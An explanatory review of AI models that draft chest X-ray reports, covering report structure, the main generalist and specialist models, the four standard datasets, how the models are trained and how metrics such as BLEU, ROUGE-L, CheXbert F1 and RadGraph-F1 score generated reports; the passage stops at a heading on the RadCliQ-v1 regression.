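# Generalist Medical AI Models That Write Chest X-ray Reports: Benchmarks, Metrics and Reliability

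## What a chest X-ray report is and which models write one

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the heart, lungs, ribs and large blood vessels. X-rays pass easily through air and poorly through bone, fluid and metal, so healthy lungs look dark, while the heart, the ribs and any fluid or infection in the lungs look pale. Doctors order the exam to look for heart and lung disease and to check that pacemakers, chest tubes, feeding tubes and similar devices are in the right place. It is the most common medical imaging study in the world, according to *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a public collection of X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images, describes the picture in a short text called a radiology report. Several research groups and companies have built AI models that draft this report from the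 image.

The usual exam has a frontal view and a side (lateral) view. A patient too ill to stand often gets only a frontal view from a portable machine, which makes the heart look larger than it is. About a third of the images in the Boston hospital collection that Johnson and colleagues assembled came from portable exams. Emergency and intensive care doctors commonly read the image and act on it before a radiologist checks it. Because a flat image overlays everything between the front and back of the chest, one pale patch can have several explanations, so radiologists often hedge.

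### The parts of a report

A short invented report looks like this:

> INDICATION: Woman, 68, with three days of cough and fever.
>
> COMPARISON: Chest X-ray from four months earlier.
>
> TECHNIQUE: Frontal and lateral views.
>
> FINDINGS: New patchy opacity at the base of the right lung. Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly, unchanged. Left-sided pacemaker with leads in the expected position. No pneumothorax.
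>
> IMPRESSION: Probable right-sided pneumonia with a small effusion. Repeat X-ray in six weeks to confirm that it has cleared.

In a chest X-ray report, the Indication gives the reason for the exam, the Comparison lists earlier exams the radiologist consulted, and the Technique records how staff took the images. The Findings section describes the observations in detail. The Impression summarizes them and adds the radiologist's interpretation, often with advice on what to do next. An opacity is a pale area where the lung should be dark. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and a pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall.

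The words "new" and "unchanged" compare today's image with a prior exam, an earlier image or report of the same patient. A model that receives only today's image has no basis for either word, so writing one is a hallucination, a statement that its inputs could not support. Reporting a pneumothorax in this patient would instead be a false-positive finding, and leaving out the effusion would be an omission.

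Radiologists can word reports on the same image very differently while conveying the same clinical message. In an example from *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026), one radiologist lists every normal structure and another writes only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality." Layout varies too. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) found up to 11 differently named sections in 187,711 reports from Stanford. Nearly every report had an Impression, but only 47,328, about a quarter, had a Findings section. These Findings sections averaged 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 32 in a newer collection from many US sites.

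Most tests of AI use the radiologist's own report as the reference, so its accuracy matters. Chambon and colleagues ran an automatic labeler over the text of Stanford reports to mark 14 findings and devices as present or absent, then compared its labels with those of radiologists. Labels from the Impression had an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.93 against radiologists who had read the same reports. Against radiologists who had seen only the images, the best F1 score was 0.44. Part of that gap may exist because the radiologist on duty knew the patient's history and the annotators did not. Still, a model that matched its reference report perfectly could differ considerably from what a second radiologist would see in the image.

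### Why hospitals want drafts

The case for AI drafts starts with the volume of chest X-rays. NHS patients in England had about 8.0 million in the year to March 2026, out of 50.8 million imaging tests, according to provisional monthly counts in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). The median report came two days after the X-ray. In March 2026, 28% of reports came on the same day.

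The UK is also short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department replied, put the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecast that it would reach 40% by 2030. More than a million imaging studies missed the NHS's 28-day reporting target in 2024/25.

The 9% growth in demand in a year that the College stresses is in complex imaging such as CT and MRI, and a complex CT scan can take a radiologist far longer than a plain X-ray. Faster X-ray reporting would therefore help with the shortage mostly by freeing time for other scans. However, a little over half of the late reports were for simpler studies, so plain X-rays probably make up a good part of the backlog.

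In the census, only 11% of departments used AI to draft reports of any kind, while 58% used it to help interpret images. Only 24% of the departments with drafting tools told the College that the tools had reduced their workload, though this was the highest share for any use of AI. The College names report drafting as an area where AI could be most useful. Outside rich countries, the argument for these tools is more about getting any specialist report at all than about speed. Johnson and colleagues cite Liberia, which had two practicing radiologists for four million people.

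### Generalist and specialist models

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, usually by joining an image-reading network to a large language model. Nearly all current models that write chest X-ray reports are vision-language models, and most of their makers also present them as foundation models.

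Models that write chest X-ray reports can be generalists or specialists. A generalist model learns many medical tasks, including report writing, and many types of image. Google's Med-PaLM M, for example, handles clinical text, medical images and genomic data with a single set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. A specialist model learns mainly or only chest X-rays. CheXagent, from Stanford, can answer questions about an X-ray and list its findings as well as write the report, but it learned from chest X-ray data only, drawn from 28 public datasets. Generalists can draw on far more varied data, and a hospital could use one model for several jobs. Specialists can devote all their capacity to one kind of image and the conventions of one kind of report.

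The table lists the main models. "Open" means that outsiders can download the weights, in some cases for research only.

| Model | Maker | Year | Type | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM M | Google | 2023 | Generalist | Closed |
| Med-Gemini | Google | 2024 | Generalist | Closed |
| MedVersa | Harvard Medical School | 2024 | Generalist | Open |
| MedGemma | Google | 2025 | Generalist | Open |
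| Lingshu | Alibaba | 2025 | Generalist | Open |
| CheXagent | Stanford University | 2024 | Specialist | Open |
| MAIRA-2 | Microsoft | 2024 | Specialist | Open |
| Libra | University of Glasgow | 2025 | Specialist | Open |
| MAIRA-X | Microsoft | 2025 | Specialist | Closed |
| CheXOne | Stanford University | 2026 | Specialist | Open |

Some systems fall between the two types. Harrison.Rad 1.5, from the company Harrison.ai, covers plain X-rays of the whole body and mammograms but not CT or MRI (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). It is not cleared for clinical use. General-purpose chatbots can also write a report on request, and evaluators often include a chatbot for comparison.

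Anyone with the hardware can run an open model on any test they choose. Jeong and colleagues tested nine open models, two generalists (MedGemma and MedVersa) and seven specialists. Nobody outside Google can test Med-PaLM M or Med-Gemini this way, so most of what the public knows about those two comes from Google.

### The four datasets

Almost every test draws on the same four collections of chest X-rays with their reports. In each, the unit is the study, meaning one exam with its report and one or more images.

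MIMIC-CXR is the dataset that developers use most. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2011 to 2016. Johnson and colleagues included everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, then added all the other chest X-rays of the same people. The official test split has 3,269 studies, but papers report results on different numbers of them, because they include only studies with an identifiable Findings section and use different methods to identify it. For *ReXrank*, a public leaderboard for report-writing models, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched for section headings by keyword and tested on 2,347 studies. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to extract the sections and kept 2,882. Two scores reported on the MIMIC-CXR test set may therefore come from sets that differ by more than 500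 studies.

IU X-ray, also known as Open-I, is much smaller. According to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, it comes from two hospital systems in Indiana. It pairs 7,470 images with 3,955 reports. Most researchers test on the same 590 studies, a split first used for an early report-writing model. Because the collection is small, it is now used more often for testing than for training.

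CheXpert Plus adds the written reports to an older Stanford image collection. It has 223,228 images from 187,711 studies of 64,725 patients. Stanford has not released the test set, so evaluators use the official validation set of 200 studies, only 61 of which have a Findings section. Model rankings on CheXpert Plus Findings therefore depend on a few dozen patients, and small differences between models mean very little.

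ReXGradient is the newest and most varied of these datasets. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) released 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 sites in three US health systems, including a public test set of 10,000 studies. A further 10,000 studies, from 67 US sites, form a private test set for the ReXrank leaderboard. Because nobody outside can download these, models cannot have been trained on them. Under the data agreement, the public images are reduced to a quarter of their original dimensions, which could hide fine detail such as a thin line of air at the edge of a lung.

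When ReXrank opened in 2024, most of its 16 models had learned from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus or IU X-ray, and the leaderboard tested them on held-out studies from the same three datasets. MedVersa, for example, learned report writing from the training and validation parts of MIMIC-CXR. Holding out the test studies prevents a model from repeating memorized reports, but a model trained on MIMIC-CXR still has the advantage of having learned one Boston hospital's phrases, usual order of topics and mix of patients. The ReXrank team added the private test set partly for this reason. That safeguard has probably weakened a little since 2025, because the public ReXGradient studies come from the same supplier, Gradient Health, and developers can now train on reports that resemble the private ones.

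All four collections are American and in English, so they provide little evidence of how a model would perform with another country's patients, machines or reporting habits.

### Most tests ask only for the Findings

Models could in principle write both main parts of the report, the Findings and the Impression, but most tests require only the Findings. Jeong and colleagues counted 29 models listed on the ReXrank leaderboard for Findings alone on 9 September 2026, and 9 for Findings and Impression together. Usually the model receives the images, sometimes with the Indication, Technique and Comparison text, and its output is scored against the radiologist's Findings.

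In the invented report above, such a test would cover the opacity, the effusion, the heart, the pacemaker and the absent pneumothorax, but not the word "pneumonia" or the advice to repeat the X-ray in six weeks, which appear only in the Impression. Another radiologist might have put the diagnosis in the Findings, where the test would have scored it. Many tests also withhold the earlier images, as Jeong and colleagues did, even though the reference report contains words like "new" and "unchanged". The model then has to guess at these words or lose credit for omitting them.

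## How the models turn an image into a report

Models that write chest X-ray reports work in two steps. An image encoder turns the X-ray into lists of numbers, and a language model writes text from those numbers. Models already worked this way in 2022, when *On the Importance of Image Encoding in Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Nazarov, Yaqub and Nandakumar) compared different encoders. The language model has changed most since then. R2Gen, published in 2020, has 83.5 million parameters (learned weights) in total, according to *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026). Current models use a general-purpose language model with billions of parameters, which could write fluent English before it was given any X-rays.

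### From pixels to sentences

Microsoft's specialist model MAIRA-2 has a typical design, which Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *MAIRA-2*. Suppose it receives the frontal X-ray of the 68-year-old woman in the invented report, who has a patchy opacity and a small effusion on the right.

Software first shrinks the image until its shorter side is 518 pixels long, crops it to a square and cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369 in all. If the square spans 40 cm of the patient, each patch is about 1 cm wide.

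The image encoder, a neural network with 87 million parameters, then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch at the base of the right lung also depends on the tissue around it and on the same spot in the left lung. The vectors do not include labels such as "effusion".

A smaller network, the adapter, converts each patch's vector into the kind of vector the language model uses for words, so the 1,369 patches can appear in the prompt alongside ordinary text. MAIRA-2's prompt contains an instruction to interpret the X-ray, the image vectors, a request for the findings, and the Indication, Technique and Comparison text, with "N/A" for any missing section. A lateral view and an earlier frontal image each add another 1,369 vectors, so the language model may receive more than 4,000 image vectors to write a Findings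 section of about a hundred tokens.

The language model, Vicuna, has 7 billion parameters and calculates each token's probability of coming next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the model produces a token that ends the report. Most of these steps are nearly automatic. After "small right pleural", for example, almost any model would put "effusion". The clinical content depends on a few steps, such as the choice between "right" and "left" or between "no" and "small". The software can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities or always take the most likely one, as Google did when it tested its generalist model MedGemma 1.5.

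MAIRA-2 can also write the coordinates of a box after a sentence to show where the finding is on the image. This makes a draft report easier for a radiologist to check.

Some systems produce a list of named findings before they write the report. One of the models in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) has an encoder that marks suspicious regions and sorts them into 61 categories, and its language model writes from that output. A developer can inspect such a list more easily than thousands of unlabeled vectors, but a finding outside the 61 categories is probably harder for the model to report.

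### What the training loss rewards

To train the language model, developers give it X-rays together with the reports that radiologists wrote for them. Call the image and the rest of the prompt x, and the tokens of the report w₁, w₂ and so on. At each position the model receives x and the radiologist's tokens up to that point, and calculates a probability for the next token. The training loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the radiologist's actual tokens:

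> L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total over hundreds of thousands of reports. Bannur and colleagues used this loss, called next-token cross-entropy, for MAIRA-2, and Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used it for its successor, MAIRA-X, in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*.

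The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often radiologists wrote each word in similar circumstances. It does not measure whether a statement is true of the patient, and the image lowers it only by helping to predict the next word. Suppose the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for 100 X-rays, and the radiologist reported a faint pneumothorax in four of them. The loss is then lowest when the model gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 96%. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will write "no pneumothorax" in all 100 drafts, and four of them will be wrong. When a finding is clear in the image, as with a large effusion, using the image lowers the loss, which is how the models learn to describe disease.

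The loss also isn't weighted by harm, so putting an effusion on the wrong side adds no more to it than using an unexpected synonym with the same probability. Many tokens in a report are easy to predict without much detail from the image. Tu, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, the paper on Google's Med-PaLM M, note that reports in MIMIC-CXR draw on a fairly small set of template sentences and a limited number of conditions.

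Developers sometimes add to this uniformity. Sharma and colleagues found that 222,582 of the reports in their dataset, about 9%, had Findings sections of four words or fewer, and inspection showed that these reports described normal X-rays. On the advice of radiologists, they replaced each of these sections with the same short text describing clear lungs, a normal heart outline and no pneumothorax or effusion. MAIRA-X therefore learned one exact wording for many normal exams.

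One experiment with MAIRA-X shows how much of a model's training goes into wording. Researchers trained the model on reports from the Mayo Clinic and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston, before and after one extra pass through the Boston training reports. On a scale of 0 to 100, overlap in wording with the reference reports (a metric called ROUGE-L) rose from 20.0 to 41.3. Agreement on 14 types of finding, measured by an automatic labeler that read both reports, rose only from 40.2 to 47.2. The extra pass probably taught the model mostly how Boston radiologists write. Some of the gain in findings may also reflect local reporting habits, since hospitals differ in which minor findings they mention.

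### The stages of training

Developers usually train the image encoder first. In contrastive pretraining, they train an image encoder and a text encoder together on a large collection of images with matching texts. They compare the vector of every image in a batch with the vector of every text, and training makes the vectors of true pairs more alike and those of mismatched pairs less alike. To do this, the image encoder has to capture whatever in an image distinguishes its caption or report from others. MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, is a medical version of SigLIP, a Google encoder trained this way.

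In contrastive training, details that the texts seldom mention have little influence on the encoder. Microsoft's MAIRA models use RAD-DINO, an encoder that learns from X-rays without text. For MAIRA-2, Microsoft retrained it on 1.4 million images. Sharma and colleagues report that, when Microsoft released RAD-DINO, it outperformed contrastively trained encoders on several X-ray tasks, including report generation. Nazarov and colleagues had found earlier that contrastive-style encoders did about as well as older designs on measures of wording, while an encoder that captured finer detail beat all the others on both wording and clinical accuracy.

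Report training comes next and uses the loss described above. In MAIRA-2, the adapter started from random weights and the language model from Vicuna's existing weights. Training updated both, kept the encoder frozen, and made three passes through 510,848 examples. MAIRA-X also had a frozen encoder, but it needed only one pass through almost two million studies because further passes brought no improvement. That pass took 16 high-end graphics processors two days and 18 hours. Freezing the encoder saves computing time, but report training cannot recover details that the encoder's vectors miss, such as a faint line at the edge of a lung.

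Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow written requests, so that one model can do several jobs. Tu and colleagues combined it with training on report writing. In their prompt for chest X-rays, they asked Med-PaLM M to cover lines and tubes, pneumothorax, effusion, opacities, heart size, the middle of the chest and the bones. The prompt also included the view, the reason for the exam and one sample report, without its image, to show the expected format. Leaving out the sample's image reduced the computation needed for training and prevented the model from mixing up two pictures.

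Google trained MedGemma 1.5 in more stages, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). It first trained the model further on medical images and text. It then used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of larger or more specialized "teacher" models. The small model therefore learns from a range of plausible words instead of the single word that one radiologist chose. Finally, Google used reinforcement learning, which scores whole outputs instead of single tokens.

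### Four generalist designs

Tu and colleagues at Google presented Med-PaLM M in 2023 as the first generalist medical model. Its 14 tasks come from 12 datasets with more than a million examples, including exam questions, skin photographs, mammograms, DNA data and chest X-rays. The researchers set up every task so that the model answers in text. To classify a skin lesion, for example, it answers a multiple-choice question.

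Med-PaLM M is a version of PaLM-E, a general model that Google built for robots, with all of its parameters, including those of the image encoder, trained further on medical data. On RadGraph F1, which compares the findings and their relations in two reports on a scale of 0 to 100, the 84-billion-parameter version scored 11.7 before medical training and 26.7 after.

*A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024) describes MedVersa, a system from Harvard Medical School. Its language model either writes the answer itself or calls on separate vision modules that locate or outline structures, since words are poorly suited to tracing a tumor or the edge of an organ. Training therefore uses both texts and marked-up images. The team assembled more than 13 million examples for 11 tasks, using X-rays, CT scans and skin images. Most of the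 images were X-rays, because these are widely available and often come with reports.

MedGemma is a family of open models that Google adapted from its general Gemma models. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* included the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 1.5 in its comparisons in October 2026. This version takes images of 896 by 896 pixels and can also handle CT and MRI scans, pathology slides and pairs of X-rays from different dates. Like MedVersa, the first MedGemma learned report writing mainly from MIMIC-CXR, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. For version 1.5, Google added 605,732 examples from a large Indian hospital system, more than MAIRA-2's entire training set. It also added about 450,000 CT and MRI examples and 336,000 pathology slides.

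The same October comparison included the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Lingshu. Lingshu adapts Alibaba's general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to medicine, much as MedGemma adapts Gemma.

### The specialists

Specialist models mostly use the same components as generalist models, but differ in their training data and in the context they receive with each image. MAIRA-2 was trained on three datasets: MIMIC-CXR, PadChest, with reports that GPT-4 had translated from Spanish, and a private set from several US hospitals, which supplied about half of the examples. About 14% of the examples had boxes marking the findings on the image.

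MAIRA-X learned from far more studies than MAIRA-2. Its dataset holds 2,427,411 Mayo Clinic studies of 744,860 patients, from 2007 to 2023, and 1,964,699 of these studies served for training. About 70% of the studies have a linked prior exam. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built the model with particular attention to lines and tubes, which appear in about 24% of the studies. They used a 13-billion-parameter language model and made several changes for this purpose:

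- They resized images instead of cropping them, so that the ends of tubes near the edge stay visible.
- They asked for lines and tubes explicitly in the prompt.
- They showed the model exams with a misplaced device twice as often, because only 7.7% of the devices in the reports are in the wrong place.

The MAIRA-X team also used GPT-4o, a general language model, to clean the reports and to move information that appeared only in the Impression into the Findings. A Findings section from MAIRA-X may therefore contain conclusions that another hospital would put in the Impression. All the data come from one institution, and 91.5% of the patients are White. The team found similar performance across demographic groups, but the non-White groups were small.

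Libra, from the University of Glasgow, focuses on change over time. Its adapter combines the current and earlier images before they reach the language model. MAIRA-2 instead places the images one after the other in the prompt, and the language model compares them.

### What each input adds

A radiologist usually has other information besides a single frontal image, including the Indication and the prior exams listed in the Comparison section. A lateral view can show a collapsed vertebra or a small effusion hidden behind the diaphragm. The Technique section sometimes gives the patient's position, which changes how fluid and air look on the image.

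Bannur and colleagues measured how much most of these inputs help by training MAIRA-2 repeatedly, each time without one or two of them. They tested a slightly earlier version of the model on MIMIC-CXR. They did not test the Indication, because earlier studies had shown that it helps. In the table, the findings score is the agreement on 14 types of finding and the wording score is ROUGE-L, both from 0 to 100.

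| Test exams | Left out of training and testing | Findings score | Wording score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,181 with a prior exam | Nothing | 43.7 | 38.4 |
| | Prior image and report | 40.0 | 38.2 |
| | Comparison | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| | All three | 39.3 | 33.9 |
| 1,116 with a lateral view | Nothing | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| | Lateral image | 39.1 | 40.4 |
| | Technique | 36.1 | 37.2 |
| | Both | 39.0 | 36.8 |

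The prior exam improved the findings but hardly affected the wording. Removing the Comparison section lowered the wording score by 3.5 points, while its effect on the findings was within the margin of error. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the model uses the Comparison section to decide whether to write about change at all, and the prior exam to describe the change correctly. Without any of the three inputs, the model still mentioned a comparison in about three-quarters of its reports, as one would expect from the training loss.

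The lateral image made no measurable difference to either score. The Technique section already indicated that a lateral view existed, and the model used this to write about that view even without receiving the image. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that MAIRA-2 may not fully use the extra images and may rely on shortcuts in the text. The lateral view could still matter for some findings. When they withheld both the lateral image and the Technique section from the fully trained model, its F1 score for pleural effusion fell from 71.4 to 64.7, although the margins of error overlap.

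Withholding an input only at test time lowers a model's score more than training without it. A MAIRA-2 trained with prior exams and Comparison sections scored 35.8 for findings when it received neither, while a version trained without them scored 39.3. Many tests supply only the current images, so a model trained with more inputs may do worse in them than it would in a hospital that supplies them all.

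Google took the opposite approach to missing priors. It removed mentions of change over time from the X-ray reports during MedGemma 1.5's pretraining. According to *PaliGemma 2* (2024), Google had also used a language model to delete references to previous X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR reports before training that earlier, general model. A model trained on such reports should be less likely to write "unchanged" without evidence, but it also gets less training in describing change, which is often what the doctor who ordered the exam wants to know.

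### Size, resolution and breadth

Larger language models have improved the reports surprisingly little. Tu and colleagues trained Med-PaLM M in three sizes. Accuracy on a set of US medical exam questions rose from 29% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, but RadGraph F1 on X-ray reports was 25.2 with 12 billion parameters, 26.7 with 84 billion and 26.1 with 562 billion.

The two larger versions used the same image encoder, which may have limited both. Tu and colleagues also note that the largest version was trained for fewer steps and tended to write longer text. Other teams have also found larger models performing about the same as smaller ones. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version 1.5 scored 27.2 on the same metric, and the older 27-billion version scored 27.0. In a small pilot for *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, a thoracic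 radiologist found a model with 32 billion parameters comparable to one with 7 billion.

A 13-billion-parameter version of MAIRA-2 was no better than the 7-billion one. But for MAIRA-X, which used Mayo's much larger dataset, the 13-billion Vicuna beat the smaller language models that Sharma and colleagues tried. They conclude that a larger model can make use of more data, though the smaller models came from different families, so size may not be the only reason.

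Newer models receive higher-resolution images. If an X-ray covers 40 cm, each pixel covers 1.8 mm in Med-PaLM M's images (224 by 224 pixels), 0.8 mm in MAIRA-2's and 0.45 mm in MedGemma 1.5's. At 1.8 mm, the thin line that marks a small pneumothorax can disappear before the image reaches the encoder.

Besides pixel size, detail depends on how many vectors represent the image, because the language model receives these vectors instead of the pixels. MedGemma condenses each image into 256 vectors, equivalent to a 16 by 16 grid, so each represents an area about 2.5 cm wide. In MAIRA-2, each represents an area 1.1 cm wide. Generalist models have a reason to use few vectors per image, since a CT scan can contain dozens of slices. MedGemma 1.5 accepts up to 85 slices, which take up 21,760 vectors. In *PaliGemma 2*, higher resolution and a larger model each brought modest gains in report writing.

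Training on additional tasks can help. Tu and colleagues trained a second 84-billion-parameter Med-PaLM M without the task of classifying chest X-rays, and it did slightly worse on all nine report metrics, with a RadGraph F1 of 26.1 instead of 26.7. Zhou and colleagues found an average gain of 4.1% across tasks when MedVersa learned from marked-up images as well as text. For MAIRA-2, training on ordinary reports greatly improved the reports with boxes, but training on boxes did not improve ordinary reports.

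It is harder to tell whether breadth itself helps. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that MedVersa wrote better Findings than MAIRA-1, Microsoft's specialist at the time. Sharma and colleagues, who built a specialist, write that specialists have consistently surpassed generalists. The models in these comparisons differ in X-ray data, inputs and encoders as well as in breadth. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same chest X-rays and also train one of them on CT scans, skin photographs and pathology slides.

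## How a generated report is scored against a radiologist's report

Automatic metrics score a generated report by comparing its text with the radiologist's reference report. None of them uses the X-ray itself, so a finding that the radiologist left out counts as absent even if it is plainly visible. The metrics differ mainly in what they extract from the texts before comparing them: words, disease labels, medical terms and the links between them, or a list of errors produced by a language model.

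An invented reference report and three candidates show how the metrics behave:

> REFERENCE: Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax.
>
> CANDIDATE A: Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax.
>
> CANDIDATE B: Trace fluid at the left costophrenic angle. Heart slightly enlarged. No pneumothorax.
>
> NORMAL TEMPLATE: No pleural effusion. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax.

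Candidate A differs from the reference by one word, which puts the effusion on the wrong side. A doctor who relied on it could try to drain the healthy side. Fluid around the lung often settles first at the costophrenic angle, the corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, so B describes the same patient as the reference in different words, and a good metric should rank it first. The normal template is an image-blind baseline, a fixed "everything normal" text written without looking at the X-ray, and here it misses both abnormalities.

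### Word overlap

The oldest metrics count shared words. Word precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and word recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, A has a precision of 7/8. B shares only "left", "no" and "pneumothorax" with the reference, so its precision is 3/12. The template has a higher precision than B, at 4/8, because "pleural" and "effusion" match even though it rules the effusion out.

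BLEU, which comes from machine translation, combines the precision of single words with that of longer runs of words. BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs. It is the square root of the product of their precisions, lowered for candidates shorter than the reference. Five of A's seven word pairs occur in the reference, so its BLEU-2 is √(7/8 × 5/7), or 0.79. Only one of B's eleven pairs, "no pneumothorax", occurs in the reference, so B scores 0.15. The template scores 0.38.

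ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that sequence by the candidate's length gives a precision, and dividing it by the reference's length gives a recall. The F1 score combines them:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For A, the shared sequence is seven words long, so precision and recall are both 7/8 and ROUGE-L is 0.88. B scores 0.30 and the template scores 0.50.

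BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and software pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarities serve as precision and recall. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review, notes that "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" could get a high BERTScore despite sharing almost no words. It adds that BERTScore ignores factual accuracy and can reward a plausible but wrong statement. In the earlier example, B would gain because "enlarged" resembles "cardiomegaly". But "left" and "right" occur in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors are probably similar, and A would lose very little.

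BERTScore also depends on its settings. In *RadEval*, a public toolkit that collects many of these metrics, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies used different language models, took vectors from different numbers of layers, and differed in whether they rescaled the result against a baseline. Two papers can therefore report different BERTScores for identical reports.

### Disease labels

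A second approach reduces each report to a checklist, using the kind of automatic labeler that Chambon and colleagues ran on the Stanford reports. Thirteen of the 14 labels are findings such as pneumothorax, edema and "support devices", and the last is "no finding". The original CheXpert labeler worked by rules, and its successor CheXbert is a neural network. The metric, CheXbert F1, treats the reference's labels as correct. If TP is the number of labels present in both reports, FP the number present only in the candidate and FN the number present only in the reference, then:

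> F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

This is the same F1 as before, written with counts. The reference has two positive labels, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly. Candidate A's labels match exactly because the checklist doesn't record left or right, so A scores 1. B also scores 1 if the labeler counts fluid at the costophrenic angle as an effusion. Otherwise, TP is 1, FN is 1 and B scores 0.67. The template has neither positive label and scores 0, so this metric at least penalizes a report that misses all the disease.

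The labels omit location, size and severity. A feeding tube that ends in the lung gets the same "support devices" label as one that ends in the stomach, although the first is an emergency. Findings outside the list don't affect the score. SRR-BERT, a newer labeler that RadEval includes, extends the list to 55 labels.

Published label scores are hard to compare because researchers calculate them in different ways. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, another 2026 review, distinguishes F1-14, which uses all the labels, from F1-5, which uses only atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. F1-5 leaves out pneumothorax, one of the most urgent findings.

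The averaging method also affects the score, and a micro average can be high even when a model misses every case of a rare and dangerous finding. Suppose a test set has 100 effusions and four pneumothoraces, and a model finds 80 of the effusions, reports 20 that are not there and misses every pneumothorax. Its F1 is 0.80 for effusion and 0 for pneumothorax. The macro average, which is the mean of the two, is 0.40. The micro average, which pools the counts before calculating F1, is 0.78.

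The labeler itself makes mistakes, and its accuracy can vary between hospitals' reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, which describes the report-writing model Janus-Pro-CXR, found that CheXbert performed unevenly on the study's own dataset. The developers built a second labeler from a DeepSeek language model and reported scores from both.

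A related metric, CheXbert vector similarity (also called SembScore), is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CheXbert produces for the two reports, rather than an F1 score.

### Entities and relations

RadGraph-F1 compares the medical terms in the two reports and how those terms are related. A trained extractor turns each report into a graph. The nodes are entities, which are terms for body parts and observations, and the edges are relations between them, such as one term modifying another. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the calculation. Two entities match if they have the same text and type, and two relations match if they have the same type and connect matching entities. The score is the average of the entity F1 and the relation F1.

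A plausible extraction of the reference has seven entities: small, left, pleural, effusion, mild, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax. Pneumothorax has the type "absent", which is how the graph represents "no". The extraction also has four relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", "mild" modifies "cardiomegaly", and a location relation links "effusion" to "pleural".

Candidate A matches six of the seven entities and three of the four relations, for F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.75 and a RadGraph-F1 of 0.80. B probably yields nine entities. Only "left" and the absent pneumothorax match, and none of its relations do, so its entity F1 is 0.25, its relation F1 is 0, and the average is 0.13. The template gets about 0.15, slightly more than B, because "pleural" and the absent pneumothorax match. Unlike word overlap, RadGraph-F1 distinguishes the template's absent effusion from the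 reference's present one. But it compares entities by their exact words, so it does not match "heart enlarged" with "cardiomegaly".

Errors by the extractor add noise to the score. According to *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a study of one report-writing model, the extractor reaches an F1 of only about 0.73 to 0.82 on reports it has not seen before. Even a perfectly faithful report would therefore score well below 1 if its wording differed from the reference. An exact copy of the reference would still score 1, since the extractor would make the same mistakes on both texts.

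RadGraph-F1 has several versions, which differ in how strictly they match. Xu and colleagues say the original could overstate agreement in complex reports because it scored entities and relations separately. They ran three versions on the same Findings sections, which CheXagent wrote for MIMIC-CXR, and got 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores in two papers could differ by that much solely because the papers used different versions.

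RaTEScore also extracts medical terms and their types, but it recognizes synonyms and gives more weight to terms that matter more for diagnosis. B should therefore do much better than under RadGraph-F1. How much A loses depends on the weight given to the side, which is probably small compared with the weight given to the disease. Another variant, Temporal Entity F1, compares only the words that describe change, such as "worsening" or "stable". It helps detect hallucinated comparisons with a prior exam, but it cannot separate the candidates here because none of them mentions change.

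### The RadCliQ-v1 regression

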